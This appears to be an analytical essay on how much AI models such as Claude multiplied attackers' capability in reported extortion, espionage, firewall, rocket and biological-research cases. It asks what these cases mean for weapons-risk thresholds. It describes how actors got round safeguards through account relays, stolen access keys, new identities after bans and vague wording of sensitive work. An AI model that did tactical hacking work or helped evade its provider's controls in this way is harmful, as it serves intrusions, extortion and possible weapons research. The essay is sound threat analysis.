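Anthropic refers throughout to a single cybercriminal, though it banned more than one account. Other accounts of the case are less careful. *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025), for example, attributes the same campaign to a "cybercrime gang".

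The criminal may have been quite skilled. He or she gave Claude written guidance on preferred methods, although Claude still made many of the decisions. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that one person can now do what might have taken a team, "if you're a sophisticated actor". Klein's claim is about experts, so it doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same, which is the question for thresholds about novices.

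#### The espionage campaign

Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to a shorter summary by Anthropic. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

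Klein gave the estimate of ten people in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A calculation gives a similar figure. If people did 20% of the work, each accomplished as much as five people without AI, and if they did 10%, as much as ten. But this assumes that a human team would have done everything Claude did, including producing and checking the results it sometimes invented or exaggerated, which a human team would not have needed to do.

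The calculation also leaves out building the system that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part and the one that took the most human work. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. It was therefore an organization whose operators could each do more with Claude, so the case is weak evidence about what one outsider could have achieved.

In its 2026 report, Anthropic found that several actors were using attack frameworks that anyone can download and that reproduce much of the system a state-sponsored group built in 2025. Someone working alone can now skip much of that preparation.

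#### The firewall campaign

Amazon's investigators drew on plans, notes, stolen data and code that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. Much of the code looked as if AI had written it. The investigators concluded that one person or a very small group had made the custom tools with AI, although they thought that so many tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

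The files are good evidence that AI wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence of how many people asked it to. Fewer than 600 organizations may have been affected, because some of the 600 devices apparently belonged to the same organizations.

The notes also recorded many failures. The attacker had low to medium skill, couldn't fix attacks that went wrong, and moved on when a target was well defended. AI seems to have raised the number of attempts much more than the chance of success against any one difficult target. A team with an experienced specialist might have attacked fewer companies and got further into the well-defended ones. AWS's comparison of the attacker to a "larger and more skilled team" therefore fits the amount of work better than the skill.

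### Doubts about the companies' claims

The espionage report drew the most criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. The Stack quotes another security specialist who found little in the report that outsiders could verify. It also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

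LeCun's accusation concerns motive, and a company with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made a criticism that is more useful for estimating team size. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have handled. If ordinary software could have done half of Claude's work, the group would have needed fewer than ten people without Claude, and the uplift would be smaller than Klein's estimate implies.

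Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted to be seen. If Anthropic was wrong about the state's involvement, it might also be wrong about the kind of actor. Klein cited the choice of targets and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, but said he could not reveal all the evidence.

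Anthropic published technical indicators for several of its 2026 cases, which partly answers Beaumont. Some people, including an X user quoted by The National (2026), still object that outsiders cannot check the company's claims. Indicators such as internet addresses and domain names can help a defender confirm that an attack took place, but they can't show whether one person or four people were directing it.

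### Accounts and people

Team size is hard to estimate, partly because several people can share one account and one person can open many.

One of Anthropic's biological cases involved a relay that looked like a single account but resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. It exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who took the account for one person would have attributed all of the customers' activity to a single scientist.

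It is just as easy to overestimate the number of separate actors, because one actor can use many accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian freelance team that was writing software for armed drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16 accounts between them. Another Iranian actor spread its work over free accounts in 16 nominally separate one-person organizations. Anthropic also attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models.

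The account holder may not know about the misuse. The hacktivist used only stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared under the names of Anthropic's legitimate customers. The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of operators, because people come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, and its operator returned within days under new identities.

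Investigators look for links between accounts, such as shared servers, nicknames, languages and working hours. The state-sponsored group in the 2025 espionage case mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which suggests salaried staff but doesn't show how many there were. Working hours will probably become less informative as AI agents do more of the work. The Chinese-speaking espionage group had systems that kept searching for software flaws while their owners were away, which could look like a second shift of human workers.

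Miscounting the people behind a campaign leads to a wrong estimate of uplift. Suppose a campaign would have taken ten people without AI. If one person ran it, AI multiplied that person's output by ten, but if three people shared the account, AI multiplied each person's output by only about 3.3, even though the victims and messages would be the same.

### The biological cases

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. All five involved working scientists, and most had links to state institutions or funding. One case was the covert platform, which served dozens of life scientists. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu.

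Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Vaccine and weapons developers may need the same knowledge. The scientists hid their identity or location, but Anthropic doesn't offer its services in their countries, so even someone with a harmless project would have had to get around its controls. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports, which could be a sign of a secret weapons program or of ordinary confidentiality.

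Anthropic's filters blocked the initial requests on the covert platform and limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. By design, they did not block the work on toxins, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) refers to five "concerning chats" that Anthropic blocked, which makes the cases sound smaller and the safeguards stronger than they were.

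The models' help varied widely. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got limited, mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. A customer of the relay used the more capable Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application, including its central hypothesis, in about an hour. This is closer to what a scientific colleague does, but nobody outside the laboratory knows whether the customer could have written the application alone in a month or couldn't have written it at all.

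Anthropic also cites the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Only those who knew the real purpose would count towards team size, so a program like this could count as a small team despite its thousands of employees. A scientist who asks Claude for help may therefore not know the project's purpose, and even a full record of the conversation would not reveal it.

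Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes its five cases as evidence that such institutions evade its controls to do research with possible military uses, but not as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack close. None of the five involved a lone beginner, so they provide little evidence about the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds.

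### From computers to laboratories

The cyber cases show that some people with harmful aims use AI in place of colleagues and work hard to get around safeguards. This matters for weapons thresholds too, because a weapons project also involves reading, planning and programming. The cases also give developers reason not to assume that a lone user will give up after one refusal.

But the cases can't show how likely such a person is to succeed with a weapon. An attacker on the internet can fail often and lose little each time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and AI lets him try 1,000 targets instead of 100, he can expect ten victims instead of one, even though he is no better at any single attack. A team with one laboratory and limited materials can't multiply its attempts like this, so its chance of success depends much more on doing each step properly.

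OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity does not specify an actor, so a campaign run mostly by AI is fairly direct evidence about whether a model has reached it. For a weapons threshold that does specify one, investigators would also need to know the actor's skills and resources, which are often as uncertain as the number of people involved.

A case from northern Yemen comes closer to a weapons project because it combined software with hardware. A cell there used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guided rockets and missiles. Its members gave several copies of Claude different roles, much as the head of a small engineering team would. They already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they still had to build and test-fire a rocket themselves. The test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever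 produced a working weapon.

No published case describes a lone novice making a biological weapon, but this is only weak reassurance. Anthropic can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. It also notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. A careful person working alone could ask questions that look like ordinary science, and might never appear in a threat report.
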